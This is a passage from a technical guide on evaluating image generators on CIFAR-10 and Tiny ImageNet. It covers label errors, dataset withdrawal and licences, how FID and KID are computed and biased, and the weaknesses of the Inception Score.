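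CIFAR-10's test labels are mostly right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a classifier to estimate how often images of each true class carry each recorded label. They then flagged the 275 images whose recorded labels the classifier scored as least likely relative to the alternatives. Five paid workers judged whether each image showed the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

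By this rule, 54 labels were wrong, or 0.54 per cent of the test set. The workers agreed on the classifier's suggested label for only 18 of these. They agreed that neither label fitted 4 others, and reached no majority on the remaining 32. The true error rate could be higher, since nobody checked the 9,725 images that the classifier had not flagged.

Some images are also too unclear for any label to be certain. CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgements on the 10,000 test images, helps to identify them. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 people online and showed each of them 200 images, 20 from every class. Participants had no time limit and clicked one of ten class names, arranged around the image in shuffled order. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as an attention check. The researchers excluded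 14 people who did badly on these checks, which left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that the labellers were unanimous on only 35.7 per cent of the images. Unanimity among 51 people is a strict test. If each person accidentally clicked a wrong class 2 per cent of the time, about 36 per cent of the images would get a unanimous vote, even if every picture were clear.

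The spread of the votes gives a better idea of how much of the test set is disputed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each image's label uncertainty from the same votes, and more than 80 per cent of the images score below 0.1. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) picks out 886 images with an entropy of at least 0.25, where zero means that everyone agreed. So roughly a tenth of the test set is seriously disputed. The share might be larger with less careful labellers, because CIFAR-10H used attention checks and a limited workload to keep human error down, as *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) points out.

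Where people disagree, they mostly confuse deer with horses and cats with dogs. A generator that sometimes produces an animal halfway between a deer and a horse may therefore be reproducing a real feature of the data. A classifier is a poor tool for finding such images, because it may confidently label a sample as a horse when a person can't tell. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight classifiers, and all eight gave the same label to 83.5 per cent of the test images, including many on which people were divided.

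### Labels inherited from ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet's labels come from ImageNet, where errors are about ten times as common as in CIFAR-10. Northcutt and colleagues applied the same procedure to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83 per cent. In 597 of these, the workers checking the labels saw both the recorded class and the suggested one in the picture.

Errors are even more common among wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check all 13,450 validation images in the 269 wild-animal classes, and 12.3 per cent were mislabelled. The rate was 7 per cent for birds and 27 per cent for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half the images were mislabelled. The original labellers were members of the public who only had to confirm a suggested name, and many accepted photos of a familiar animal as a rare one. Of the 50 images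 labelled as black-footed ferrets, an endangered species, 48 showed something else, usually a pet ferret.

Luccioni and Rolnick list the ten ImageNet classes with the highest error rates, and only one of them, the tailed frog, is among Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. They found that 96 per cent of the tailed frog images were mislabelled. So were 60 per cent of the images of centipedes, another Tiny ImageNet class, mostly because they showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. These rates come from the validation set of the full ImageNet dataset, and the rates in Tiny ImageNet may be somewhat higher or lower. Anyone scoring a generator class by class should check these two classes first.

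Overlapping classes are another problem in ImageNet. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes, in 48 groups, that overlap, contain one another or usually appear together. Laptops and notebooks are separate classes, and a "tusker" is usually also an African elephant. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 151 are in Tiny ImageNet, but its smaller selection helps. It has at most one class from each overlapping group that Kisel and colleagues give as an example. It has African elephants but no tuskers, sunglasses but no "sunglass" class, bathtubs but no tubs, and computer keyboards but no space bars.

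Tiny ImageNet's smaller selection of classes does less to reduce the problem of photographs that show several objects. Kisel and colleagues estimate that between 15 and 21 per cent of ImageNet's validation images contain objects from more than one class. Tiny ImageNet leaves out some of those classes, but it includes both desks and computer keyboards, which often appear in the same picture. A generator asked for a desk can reasonably produce one with a keyboard on it, but the sample will count as a failure if the classifier labels it "computer keyboard".

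Shrinking the photographs also adds errors. ImageNet's labellers judged larger pictures, so a label can be correct for the original photograph but impossible to confirm at 64 pixels. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' network for 64-pixel photographs misclassified about a third of them. Kisel and colleagues report an error rate of 14.4 per cent for a more recent network, EfficientNetV2, on the ordinary validation set. Some of that difference comes from better network design, so it is only a rough upper estimate of the errors caused by lost detail.

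### A second test set for Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNetV2 is a small labelled alternative to Tiny ImageNet's unlabelled test set. Oehri, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *GenFormer*, made it from ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Oehri and colleagues kept the images from the 200 classes that ImageNetV2 shares with Tiny ImageNet and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, which gave 2,000 images, or 10 per class.

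Tiny ImageNetV2 is useful for checking a classifier before it is used to judge samples. One small network misclassified 50.3 per cent of the ordinary validation images and 68.0 per cent of the Tiny ImageNetV2 images, so its accuracy depends heavily on which photographs it is tested on. However, Tiny ImageNetV2 has the same weaknesses as Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images when used as a reference set for FID. It is too small, and its photographs may differ from the training data in ways unrelated to the generator.

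### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose p(c) is the share of images with the recorded label c, and p(x | c) is the distribution of images with that label. The distribution of all the images together is

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) p(x | c).

Labelling a photograph of a dog as a cat changes the distributions for both classes, but the dataset still contains the same photographs, so the overall image distribution p(x) stays the same. An unconditional generator learns only p(x), and FID in its usual form doesn't use labels, so wrong labels don't affect the generator's FID.

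A class-conditional generator learns p(x | c), including any labelling errors in the training data. If a tenth of the images labelled as cats are actually dogs, a generator that fits the data perfectly will produce a dog one in ten times it is asked for a cat. Its overall FID can still be excellent, provided it samples the classes in the same proportions as the data.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels mostly support this. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports an FID of 3.49 for a class-conditional diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with no added errors. When half the labels were wrong, the FID rose only to 3.62. The samples looked about as good as before, but many no longer matched the class requested. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the FID rose from 5.38 to 6.28. Tiny ImageNet has the same number of training images per class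 as CIFAR-100, so it may be similarly sensitive.

In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024), however, corrupted labels worsened diffusion models' overall scores, which ignore the classes, as well as the scores that use them. This is probably because correct labels make the data easier to learn, so wrong ones hurt a real network even if they would not hurt an ideal one. The effect is negligible with CIFAR-10's own labels, where ordinary training gave an FID of 1.92 and a method designed to resist wrong labels gave 1.91.

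Wrong labels have more effect on scores that use a classifier. One common check is to train a classifier on the dataset and count how often it assigns a sample to the requested class. A classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes, so a generator that repeats them may score higher. The Inception Score doesn't use CIFAR-10's labels, but it depends on ImageNet's, because Inception-v3 learned its classes from them.

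Scoring each class separately helps reveal samples that don't match their labels. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) computes FID and several other measures for each class, then averages the results. If a generator has swapped cats and dogs, both classes will score badly even though the overall FID is fine. This kind of scoring also needs correct reference labels. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a few mislabelled ones can noticeably change a class's score.

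### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited 80 Million Tiny Images and found that some of the search terms taken from WordNet were racist and misogynistic slurs. According to Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), nobody had audited the collection before, and its creators withdrew the dataset as soon as the audit appeared as a preprint.

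The creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, asked researchers to stop using the collection and to delete any copies. They decided against cleaning it up. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes their explanation that, with 80 million images of only 32 by 32 pixels, it "can be difficult for people to visually recognize its content".

CIFAR-10 stayed in use. Its ten class names are harmless, and people had checked the label of every image, which was never feasible for all of Tiny Images. One can still object to where the images came from. Recht and colleagues found an exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images, so anyone who has CIFAR-10 still has 60,000 images from a collection that its creators asked people to delete.

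Prabhu and Birhane complained about slurs in the collection and about the use of photographs without the consent of the people who took or appear in them. The usual reply answers the first complaint well, because the creators withdrew the collection over offensive content that nobody could reliably find, and CIFAR-10's 60,000 hand-checked pictures of animals and vehicles don't have that problem. The second complaint still applies. It is weaker for a tiny picture of a frog than for a picture of a person, but the photographer didn't give permission in either case.

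Consent is a more serious issue for Tiny ImageNet. Prabhu and Birhane also found pornographic and voyeuristic photographs in the 2012 version of ImageNet, some taken on beaches, and called for their removal. Tiny ImageNet includes the classes "bikini" and "miniskirt", so it is sensible to look through the images in these classes before training on them or publishing samples.

Because the source has been withdrawn, researchers can no longer draw more images from it, as both Recht and colleagues and Barz and Denzler did. This makes it hard to build a larger reference set for CIFAR-10 without introducing differences between the old and new photographs.

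### Licences

Neither dataset has a clear open licence. Krizhevsky asks users of CIFAR-10 to cite his 2009 report, but his download page doesn't include a licence. ImageNet's terms of access allow only non-commercial research and educational use, and its maintainers don't own the copyright in the photographs. Stanford distributed Tiny ImageNet as course material without separate terms, so a cautious user would assume that ImageNet's restrictions apply to it. Copies on other websites sometimes carry a more permissive licence, but whoever uploaded them can't grant rights that belong to the photographers. Academic researchers use both datasets routinely, but a company that wants to build a product on them should get legal advice.

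### Faults and remedies

| Fault | Size | Measures affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images with near-duplicates | 3.25% to about 8% | Tests for copying; FID against the test set, slightly | Use ciFAIR-10 or delete the listed images |
| Duplicates within CIFAR-10's training set | Perhaps 1,400 to 4,000 images | Memorisation | Search with a feature network and remove extra copies |
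| Duplicates in Tiny ImageNet | Unknown | Tests for copying; scores for single classes | Search all 120,000 images |
| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10's test set | At least 0.54% | Scores for single classes, slightly | Usually none needed |
| Wrong labels in ImageNet | At least 5.83%; 12.3% for wild animals | Class-conditional training; classifier-based scores | Inspect the worst classes, such as tailed frogs and centipedes |
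| ImageNet photographs showing several classes | 15% to 21% | Classifier-based scores | Accept any class visible in the image |
| Withdrawal of CIFAR-10's source | All 60,000 images | None directly, but the reference set is hard to enlarge | State the source; choose another dataset if consent is required |

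## Computing the Fréchet Inception Distance

Duplicates and wrong labels have little effect on a generator's overall FID, but details of the calculation, such as the number of samples drawn and the choice of reference set, can change it a lot even on the same dataset.

### The procedure

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID and used it to score GANs on CIFAR-10 and other datasets. Their procedure has four steps:

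1. Draw 50,000 samples from the generator.
2. Pass the samples and the reference photographs through Inception-v3, and keep the output of its last pooling layer. This gives 2,048 numbers, or features, for each image.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the features, separately for the samples and the reference set.
4. Put the two means and two covariances into the FID formula.

If x_1 to x_N are the feature lists of N images, their mean and covariance are

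m = (1/N) Σ_i x_i

C = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i (x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ.

The mean is a list of 2,048 averages. The covariance is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and every other entry measures how much two features rise and fall together. The table is symmetric, so it has about 2.1 million separate values, which is a lot to estimate from ten thousand images.

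### The formula

Write m and C for the mean and covariance of the samples, and m_w and C_w for those of the reference set. Then

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^{1/2}).

The expression ‖m − m_w‖² is the sum of the 2,048 squared differences between the means. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix square root (C C_w)^{1/2} is the matrix that gives C C_w when multiplied by itself.

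With a single feature, the covariances are variances and the calculation is short. Suppose the reference images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the samples have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The means contribute (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The variances are 1 and 1.44, and they contribute 1 + 1.44 − 2√(1 × 1.44) = 0.04, which is the squared difference between the standard deviations. The FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Samples with a standard deviation of 0.8 would give the same result, so the score doesn't show whether the samples vary too much or too little.

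The formula comes from the Wasserstein distance. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) explains this distance as the least work needed to turn one pile of dirt into another. In the version behind FID, the work for each bit of dirt is the square of the distance it travels. If both piles are normal distributions (bell curves), the plan that takes the least work in the example moves each point x to 0.5 + 1.2x, and the average squared distance moved is 0.29, the same as the FID.

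Two distributions are identical if every suitable function has the same average under both. One could test this by comparing the averages of the features, their squares, their cubes and so on. Heusel and colleagues stopped at the second power for practical reasons, so the distance uses only means and covariances. They treated the features as normally distributed because a normal distribution is the least specific one with a given mean and covariance.

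Inception features are not normally distributed, since they are never negative and about 2 per cent of them are exactly zero, as Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) note in *Demystifying MMD GANs*. FID is still well defined for such features, but it is the squared Fréchet distance between normal distributions fitted to the features, not between the feature distributions themselves.

### Choosing the images

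Heusel and colleagues used all the training images as the reference set. This is still the usual choice on CIFAR-10, typically with 50,000 generated samples. Bińkowski and colleagues compared 25,000 generated samples with the 10,000 test images. The training set is five times as large, so it gives a more precise reference, and using it allows comparison with more published scores. Unlike a held-out set, however, it rewards generators for copying training images.

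Tiny ImageNet seems to have no convention as settled as the one for CIFAR-10. The closest equivalent is to compare 50,000 generated images with all 100,000 training images. The 10,000 validation images are the obvious held-out set, provided nobody has used them to choose between versions of the generator.

The number of samples also varies. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) reports that some researchers use 50,000 and others 10,000. Scores computed from different numbers of samples are not comparable, for reasons explained below.

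Someone scoring a class-conditional generator must also choose between requesting an equal number of samples from each class and picking a class at random for every sample. With 10,000 samples and random classes, a CIFAR-10 class gets 1,000 samples give or take about 30, while a Tiny ImageNet class gets 50 give or take about 7. Equal numbers remove this chance variation and should therefore give a slightly lower FID, but they aren't an option for an unconditional generator. With either method, checking whether each class is well drawn requires a separate FID for every class.

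FID also depends on the feature network. More than one set of trained Inception-v3 weights is in circulation, and programs differ in how they enlarge small images before passing them to the network. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes clean-fid, a library that standardises this resizing. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) used two standard Inception implementations for different experiments and warns against comparing absolute FIDs across the two implementations.

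Drawing a new set of samples from the same generator changes the FID much less. Chong and Forsyth scored BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN, on CIFAR-10 with 50 separate draws of 50,000 samples. The average FID was 8.26, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Reporting the lowest of three such draws would lower the FID by about 0.04 on average. That difference is trivial for BigGAN but about as large as some gaps between the best current models.

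### Why fewer images give a higher score

An FID based on a limited number of images is too high on average. For example, the true distance between two sets of photographs from the same dataset is zero, but their means and covariances will differ slightly by chance. FID can't be negative, so these differences can only raise it.

Chong and Forsyth derive the size of this bias for generators. Suppose I is the true average of some quantity over all the images a generator could produce, and I + ξ is the estimate from N samples. The error ξ is zero on average, and its variance is proportional to 1/N. If G is a smooth function that turns the average into a score, then

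G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξG′(I) + ½ξ²G″(I).

Over many repetitions, the positive and negative values of ξ cancel out, but the values of ξ² don't, since squares are never negative. This leaves a bias of roughly K/N, where K is a constant and N is the number of samples, so doubling N roughly halves the bias.

Computing FID from a finite number of samples biases it, and the size of the bias depends on the generator. Using the same number of samples for two generators therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with the same architecture on photographs of faces, and which one had the lower FID depended on how many samples they drew.

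Bińkowski and colleagues built an example showing that FID estimates can consistently rank two models in the wrong order. They used 2,048 artificial features resembling Inception's so that they could calculate the true FIDs, which were 1,114.8 for the better model and 1,123.0 for the worse. With 50,000 samples, the worse model got the lower score in all 100 trials, averaging 1,133.7 against the better model's 1,136.2. With 100,000 samples, the ranking was right every time. The scores hardly varied between trials, so repeating the measurement at 50,000 samples would only have increased confidence in the wrong ranking.

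The bias can also favour a generator with slightly too little variety, because less varied samples give steadier estimates. Chen moved the features of each real image in a set 10 per cent closer to the average. The FID against another set of real images fell slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43, with 2,500 images in each set.

Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that researchers should never compare generators by ordinary FID seems too strict for large gaps. Bińkowski and colleagues' two models differed by less than 1 per cent, whereas the GANs that Heusel and colleagues scored at 24.8 and 29.3 on CIFAR-10 differed too much for any plausible bias to reverse their order. But good generators now score around 2 on CIFAR-10, where a bias of a few tenths can change their ranking.

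### Baselines for the two datasets

Chen's real-against-real baseline on CIFAR-10 was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Multiplying each score by the number of images per set gives 48,600 and 49,750, which are nearly equal, as the K/N rule predicts. By extrapolation, the baseline with 10,000 images in each set should be about 4.9.

The rule is inaccurate for very small sets. With 200 images on each side, it predicts about 243, but Chen measured 121.0. When there are fewer images than features, the covariance matrix has zero variance in many directions, and the approximation behind the rule no longer holds.

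Bińkowski and colleagues report a higher figure at 10,000 images, about 8.1 between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets. They drew the images with replacement, so 10,000 draws from the test set include only about 6,300 different photographs, which should raise the score. This may not be the whole explanation, since they say drawing without replacement gave similar results. The two papers may also have used different Inception implementations. A difference this large is a good reason for researchers to measure the baseline with their own code instead of copying it from a paper.

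For Tiny ImageNet, Chen gives a baseline at only one sample size. With 2,500 images in each set, the FID was 25.9, compared with 19.5 for CIFAR-10.

The two sides often have different numbers of images. If both come from the same distribution, chance differences between the means add Tr(Σ)(1/m + 1/n) to the expected FID, where m and n are now the numbers of images on the two sides and Σ is the true covariance. The contribution from the covariances shrinks in roughly the same way. Chen's measurements can therefore be scaled to other sizes:

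| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 images against 2,000 | 24.3 | not published |
| 2,500 against 2,500 | 19.5 | 25.9 |
| 10,000 against 10,000 | about 4.9 (extrapolated) | about 6.5 (extrapolated) |
| 25,000 against 25,000 | 1.99 | about 2.6 (extrapolated) |
| 10,000 held-out images against the full training set | about 3.0 (extrapolated) | about 3.6 (extrapolated) |
| 50,000 new images against the full training set | about 1.0 (extrapolated) | about 1.0 (extrapolated) |

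The last row shows roughly what a perfect generator should score under the usual procedure. A CIFAR-10 generator that scores well below 1.0 against its training set is scoring better than new photographs would, which is a reason to test it for copying. Small differences from 1.0 mean little, since another implementation could shift the baseline.

The table also helps explain why scores tend to be higher against the CIFAR-10 test set than against the training set. With 50,000 samples, switching from the 50,000 training images to the 10,000 test images should add about 2 points even for a perfect generator, because the reference set is smaller. An FID of 2 against the training set and 4 against the test set is therefore a gap one should expect even without memorisation.

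Tiny ImageNet's baseline at 2,500 images is a third higher than CIFAR-10's, although Chen used the same number of images and features for both. This suggests that Tiny ImageNet's features are more spread out, so it takes more images to estimate their mean and covariance. That would make sense for a dataset with 200 classes and more visible detail, but the comparison can't separate the effects of class count and resolution. The same FID means different things on the two datasets. With 10,000 images on each side, a score of 6 would be about a point above CIFAR-10's baseline and slightly below Tiny ImageNet's.

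The table also provides a way to check Boin's suspicion about Tiny ImageNet's validation and test photographs. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the FID between them should be about 6.5.

### Correcting for the number of samples

Because the bias is nearly proportional to 1/N, researchers can estimate what the FID would be with unlimited samples. Chong and Forsyth generate 50,000 samples and compute the FID for 15 random subsets, with sizes spaced evenly from 5,000 to 50,000. They plot these scores against 1/N, fit a straight line and read off its value where 1/N is zero. They call the result FID∞.

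Nobody can measure the FID of infinitely many samples directly, so Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID with 100,000. The predictions were very close to the measured scores. The method takes little extra computation because the program extracts the features only once.

FID∞ removes only the error from using a finite number of generated samples. The reference set is also finite, and Chong and Forsyth treat it as fixed. By the same extrapolation as in the table, a perfect CIFAR-10 generator would still have an FID∞ of about 0.5 against the 50,000 training images. The correction makes comparisons fairer among generators that don't copy training images, but a program that returned random training images would have an FID∞ of zero, which is better than the perfect generator's score.

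Bińkowski and colleagues took another route and replaced the formula. Their Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same 2,048 Inception features but compares images in pairs. The similarity of two images with features x and y is

k(x, y) = (xᵀy/d + 1)³,

where d is 2,048 and xᵀy is the sum of the products of matching features. KID is the average similarity between two different samples, plus the average similarity between two different reference images, minus twice the average similarity between a sample and a reference image. If the samples and reference images come from the same distribution, all three averages have the same expected value, s, and KID comes to s + s − 2s = 0.

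This holds for any number of images, because the expected similarity of two randomly chosen images doesn't depend on how many others are in the set. The two within-set averages must exclude pairs that compare an image with itself. Those pairs would usually raise the averages, especially in a small set, where they make up a larger share of the pairs. When the true value is zero, an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero, so a slightly negative KID is not a mistake.

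Bińkowski and colleagues compared FID and KID on CIFAR-10's training and test images. With 2,000 images from each set, KID was practically zero while FID was large. With 2,500, Chen got a KID of 0.000095 for CIFAR-10 and −0.000057 for Tiny ImageNet, so the gap between the two datasets' FID baselines disappears with KID.

Bińkowski and colleagues prove that FID has no estimator that is unbiased for every distribution. If a generator draws from one distribution with probability α and from another with probability 1 − α, the expected value of any estimate based on n samples is a polynomial in α of degree at most n. But FID depends on the standard deviation of the mixture, which is the square root of a quadratic expression in α and in general not a polynomial, so the expected estimate can't equal FID for every α.

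KID has a relatively high variance, which Chong and Forsyth suspect is why few researchers have adopted it. In Bińkowski and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, three GANs had KIDs of 0.027, 0.028 and 0.028, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, so KID couldn't separate them. A fourth GAN had a KID of 0.026, but its lead was clearer in FID, where it scored 37.5 and the others all scored around 40. KID also compares images in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged 100 estimates, each based on 1,000 images.

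KID is the safer choice for a generator scored on only a few thousand images. With 50,000 samples, most readers will want the FID to compare with earlier work, and computing the KID as well takes little extra effort.

### Equal means and covariances

The FID depends only on the means and covariances of the samples and the reference set, so using more samples can't make it measure other differences between them. If the two sets have the same mean, the first part of the formula is zero. If they also have the same covariance C, the matrix square root of C × C is C, so the second part is Tr(C + C − 2C) = 0 and the FID is zero.

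For example, when there is only one feature, a coin toss that gives −1 or +1 has the same mean (0) and standard deviation (1) as the standard normal distribution. The FID between them is therefore zero, even though the coin toss has only two possible values and the normal distribution is a smooth curve that peaks halfway between them. Chen shows that every distribution with any variation has an FID of zero to at least one different distribution. This can be the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance or, if the original is already normal, a distribution made from independent coin tosses along its main directions of variation.

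Chen tested this using Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images and artificial features that had the same mean and covariance but formed two clusters. With 2,000 samples in each set, the artificial features scored 24.5 against real ones, while real images scored 24.3. With 25,000, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99, so the extra data lowered both scores without revealing the difference between the distributions.

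Chen then adjusted the artificial features until their mean and covariance matched those of the particular reference images used. With 2,500 samples in each set, the FID was 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on Tiny ImageNet, far below the baselines of 19.5 and 25.9. The adjusted features reproduced the reference images' chance deviations, which no independent set of photographs could share. The FID can therefore fall below a baseline computed between two sets of real images.

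Changing the feature network doesn't solve the problem. Chen fitted a normal distribution to features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2, and drew artificial features from it. These features scored 33.9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.5 for real images, and 53.6 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 113.8 for real images. Most of the advantage probably arises because the fitted distribution starts from the reference set's mean and covariance, so only one of the two sets adds chance error, which should reduce the score by about half.

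Unlike FID, KID reflects skewness, or how lopsided the features are, because its kernel involves third powers. Like FID, it can still be zero for two different distributions, in this case when they agree on all averages up to the third power.

In practice, KID may miss differences that it could detect in principle. Chen altered CIFAR-10 features in four ways that kept their mean and covariance, then checked how often each measure gave a severe change a worse score than a mild one. FID did so in 45 to 55 per cent of pairs and KID in 48 to 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These tests used only 200 images in each set and features reduced to 128 numbers, so KID might do better with more data.

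### Noise that scores better than photographs

In one test, Chen used actual images instead of artificial features. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and repeatedly adjusted their pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features closer to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. Chen left the network unchanged.

The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while real ImageNet photographs that were not in the reference set scored 58.6. In a repeat on CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and real photographs scored 76.0. KID didn't separate the ImageNet noise from the photographs, since it was practically zero for both. ZID, a new measure that Chen proposes, did.

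The small number of images made this easier. With only 512 photographs, chance differences from the reference set keep the real baseline high, and the noise images could avoid them because Chen fitted them directly to that set. Chen could also adjust about 6.3 million pixel values across the 512 images to match about 2.1 million different numbers in the mean and covariance. Chen didn't report whether this also works with 50,000 images.

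This proves that a low FID doesn't guarantee realistic images. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary generators, which don't adjust their samples to match the Inception features of a known reference set. A generator that failed to learn would not produce this kind of noise by accident, because almost all noise has very different features from photographs.

FID does respond to ordinary faults. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased. Bińkowski and colleagues found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10. Chen scored a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at different numbers of sampling steps, using 200 samples. Its FID fell from 173.6 with 5 steps to 130.8 with 25, approaching the baseline of 121.0 for real images.

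The adversarial result is more relevant when Inception features are used to build the generator. Training on these features, or directly on FID, is a milder version of what Chen did, and it could improve FID without visibly improving the images. Choosing the best of many saved copies by FID carries the same risk, though a much smaller one. In such cases it makes sense to look at the samples and to report a score from a different feature network. Bischoff and colleagues recommend using several complementary distances in any case, because they can give different results on the same samples.

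### What to report with an FID

Someone else can reproduce an FID only if the report states:

- the version of the dataset, including its resolution and any images removed;
- the reference set, by its official name and number of images;
- the number of samples, and whether the score is from one draw, an average or the best of several;
- for a class-conditional generator, whether each class had the same number of samples or the classes were random;
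- the sampling settings, such as the number of steps;
- how the researchers chose the saved copy of the model, and which images they used to choose it;
- the software and its version, the Inception weights, and the method of resizing;
- the real-against-real baseline from the same code, with the number of images on each side;
- the number of separately trained models and the spread of their scores.

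## How ten or two hundred classes change the scores

FID pools all the images before comparing them, so it can't show directly whether a generator has dropped a class. The Inception Score (IS) does use class predictions, but they are for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which match CIFAR-10's ten rather badly.

### How the Inception Score works

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed IS as an automatic substitute for human judges. FID uses features from inside the Inception network, whereas IS uses its final output, a probability for each ImageNet class. Write p(y | x) for the probabilities that Inception gives to image x, and p(y) for their average over all the samples. Then

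IS = exp( average over x of Σ_y p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p(y)] ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction for one image and the average prediction. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite the formula as

log IS = H(y) − H(y | x).

H is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many labels. H(y) is the entropy of the average prediction, which rises when the samples cover more classes. H(y | x) is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which falls when Inception concentrates each prediction on fewer labels. The score ranges from 1, when every sample gets the same prediction, to 1,000.

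Suppose a generator draws K classes equally often, and Inception labels every image with certainty, using one distinct label per class. Each of the K labels then has p(y) = 1/K. For each image, only its own label contributes to the sum, adding 1 × log(1 ÷ (1/K)) = log K. The average is also log K, so IS = exp(log K) = K. This ideal score would be 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet.

The exponential of an entropy is an effective number of labels. For example, a prediction that gives 25 labels equal probability has an effective number of 25. IS is therefore the effective number of labels for the whole set divided by the effective number for a typical image.

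### Why real CIFAR-10 images can score above 10

Real CIFAR-10 photographs have an Inception Score (IS) of 11.24 in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) and 11.95 in *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017). Scores above 10 are possible because Inception has no single label for most CIFAR-10 classes. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that ImageNet divides birds into several narrower classes. Different CIFAR-10 birds can therefore get different labels, which increases the variety that IS measures.

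Inception's predictions for such small pictures are also very uncertain, which lowers the score. Barratt and Sharma measured an average entropy of 4.66 bits per CIFAR-10 image, equivalent to about 25 equally likely labels, compared with 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs (about 4 labels) and 6.51 bits for random pixels (about 90). With about 25 effective labels per image and a score of 10 or 11, CIFAR-10 as a whole must have roughly 250 to 290 effective labels, so the score is close to the number of classes largely by coincidence.

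Barratt and Sharma also list the ten labels that Inception predicts most often for CIFAR-10, which include moving van, airliner, fox squirrel and milk can. They take the odder ones as evidence that the predictions are unreliable. They explain "sorrel" as a garden herb, but in ImageNet it is a chestnut horse, which makes it a reasonable label for a horse because ImageNet has no general horse class. "Amphibian" is less apt than it looks, since the ImageNet class contains amphibious vehicles, not frogs.

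### Objections to the score

The score depends heavily on which version of the Inception network computes it. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with three versions and got 9.74, 10.85 and 11.24, although all three had ImageNet accuracies between 75.6 and 77.7 per cent. A generator's score of 10 would be higher than the real photographs' score under the first version but lower under the other two.

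The usual procedure also divides 50,000 samples into ten groups of 5,000, scores each group and averages the results. Barratt and Sharma consider 5,000 samples too few to estimate the average prediction over 1,000 labels. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the score fell slightly as the groups got smaller, from 9.91 with one group to 9.81 with twenty. They recommend computing p(y) from all the samples and dropping the exponential, so that the grouping no longer affects the score.

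Grouping can distort the score much more if a program saves a class-conditional generator's samples class by class. Each group of 5,000 CIFAR-10 samples would then contain only one class, and an ideal generator would score 1 instead of 10. A similar effect may explain why Barratt and Sharma report only about 64 for ImageNet's validation photographs. With predictions as confident as those they measured, a set of images with 1,000 evenly represented classes should score about 250, but groups with 100 classes each could not score much above 100. Shuffling the samples before grouping them avoids the problem.

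IS does not compare samples with a reference set, so a generator can outscore the real data by exaggerating the differences between classes. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with two equally common classes of numbers, with overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and +1. A generator that returned only enormous positive and negative numbers would get the maximum score of 2, because a classifier could label them with near certainty. The real numbers would score lower. With images, they adjusted random noise until Inception assigned each image to a different class with high confidence, and reached a score of 986. Slightly altered samples from a CIFAR-10 GAN reached 900 without looking any more natural.

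Ordinary damage to images can also raise their Inception Score (IS). *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (Niedermeier, Mordido and Meinel, 2020) reports that adding random noise to CIFAR-10's test photographs raised IS.

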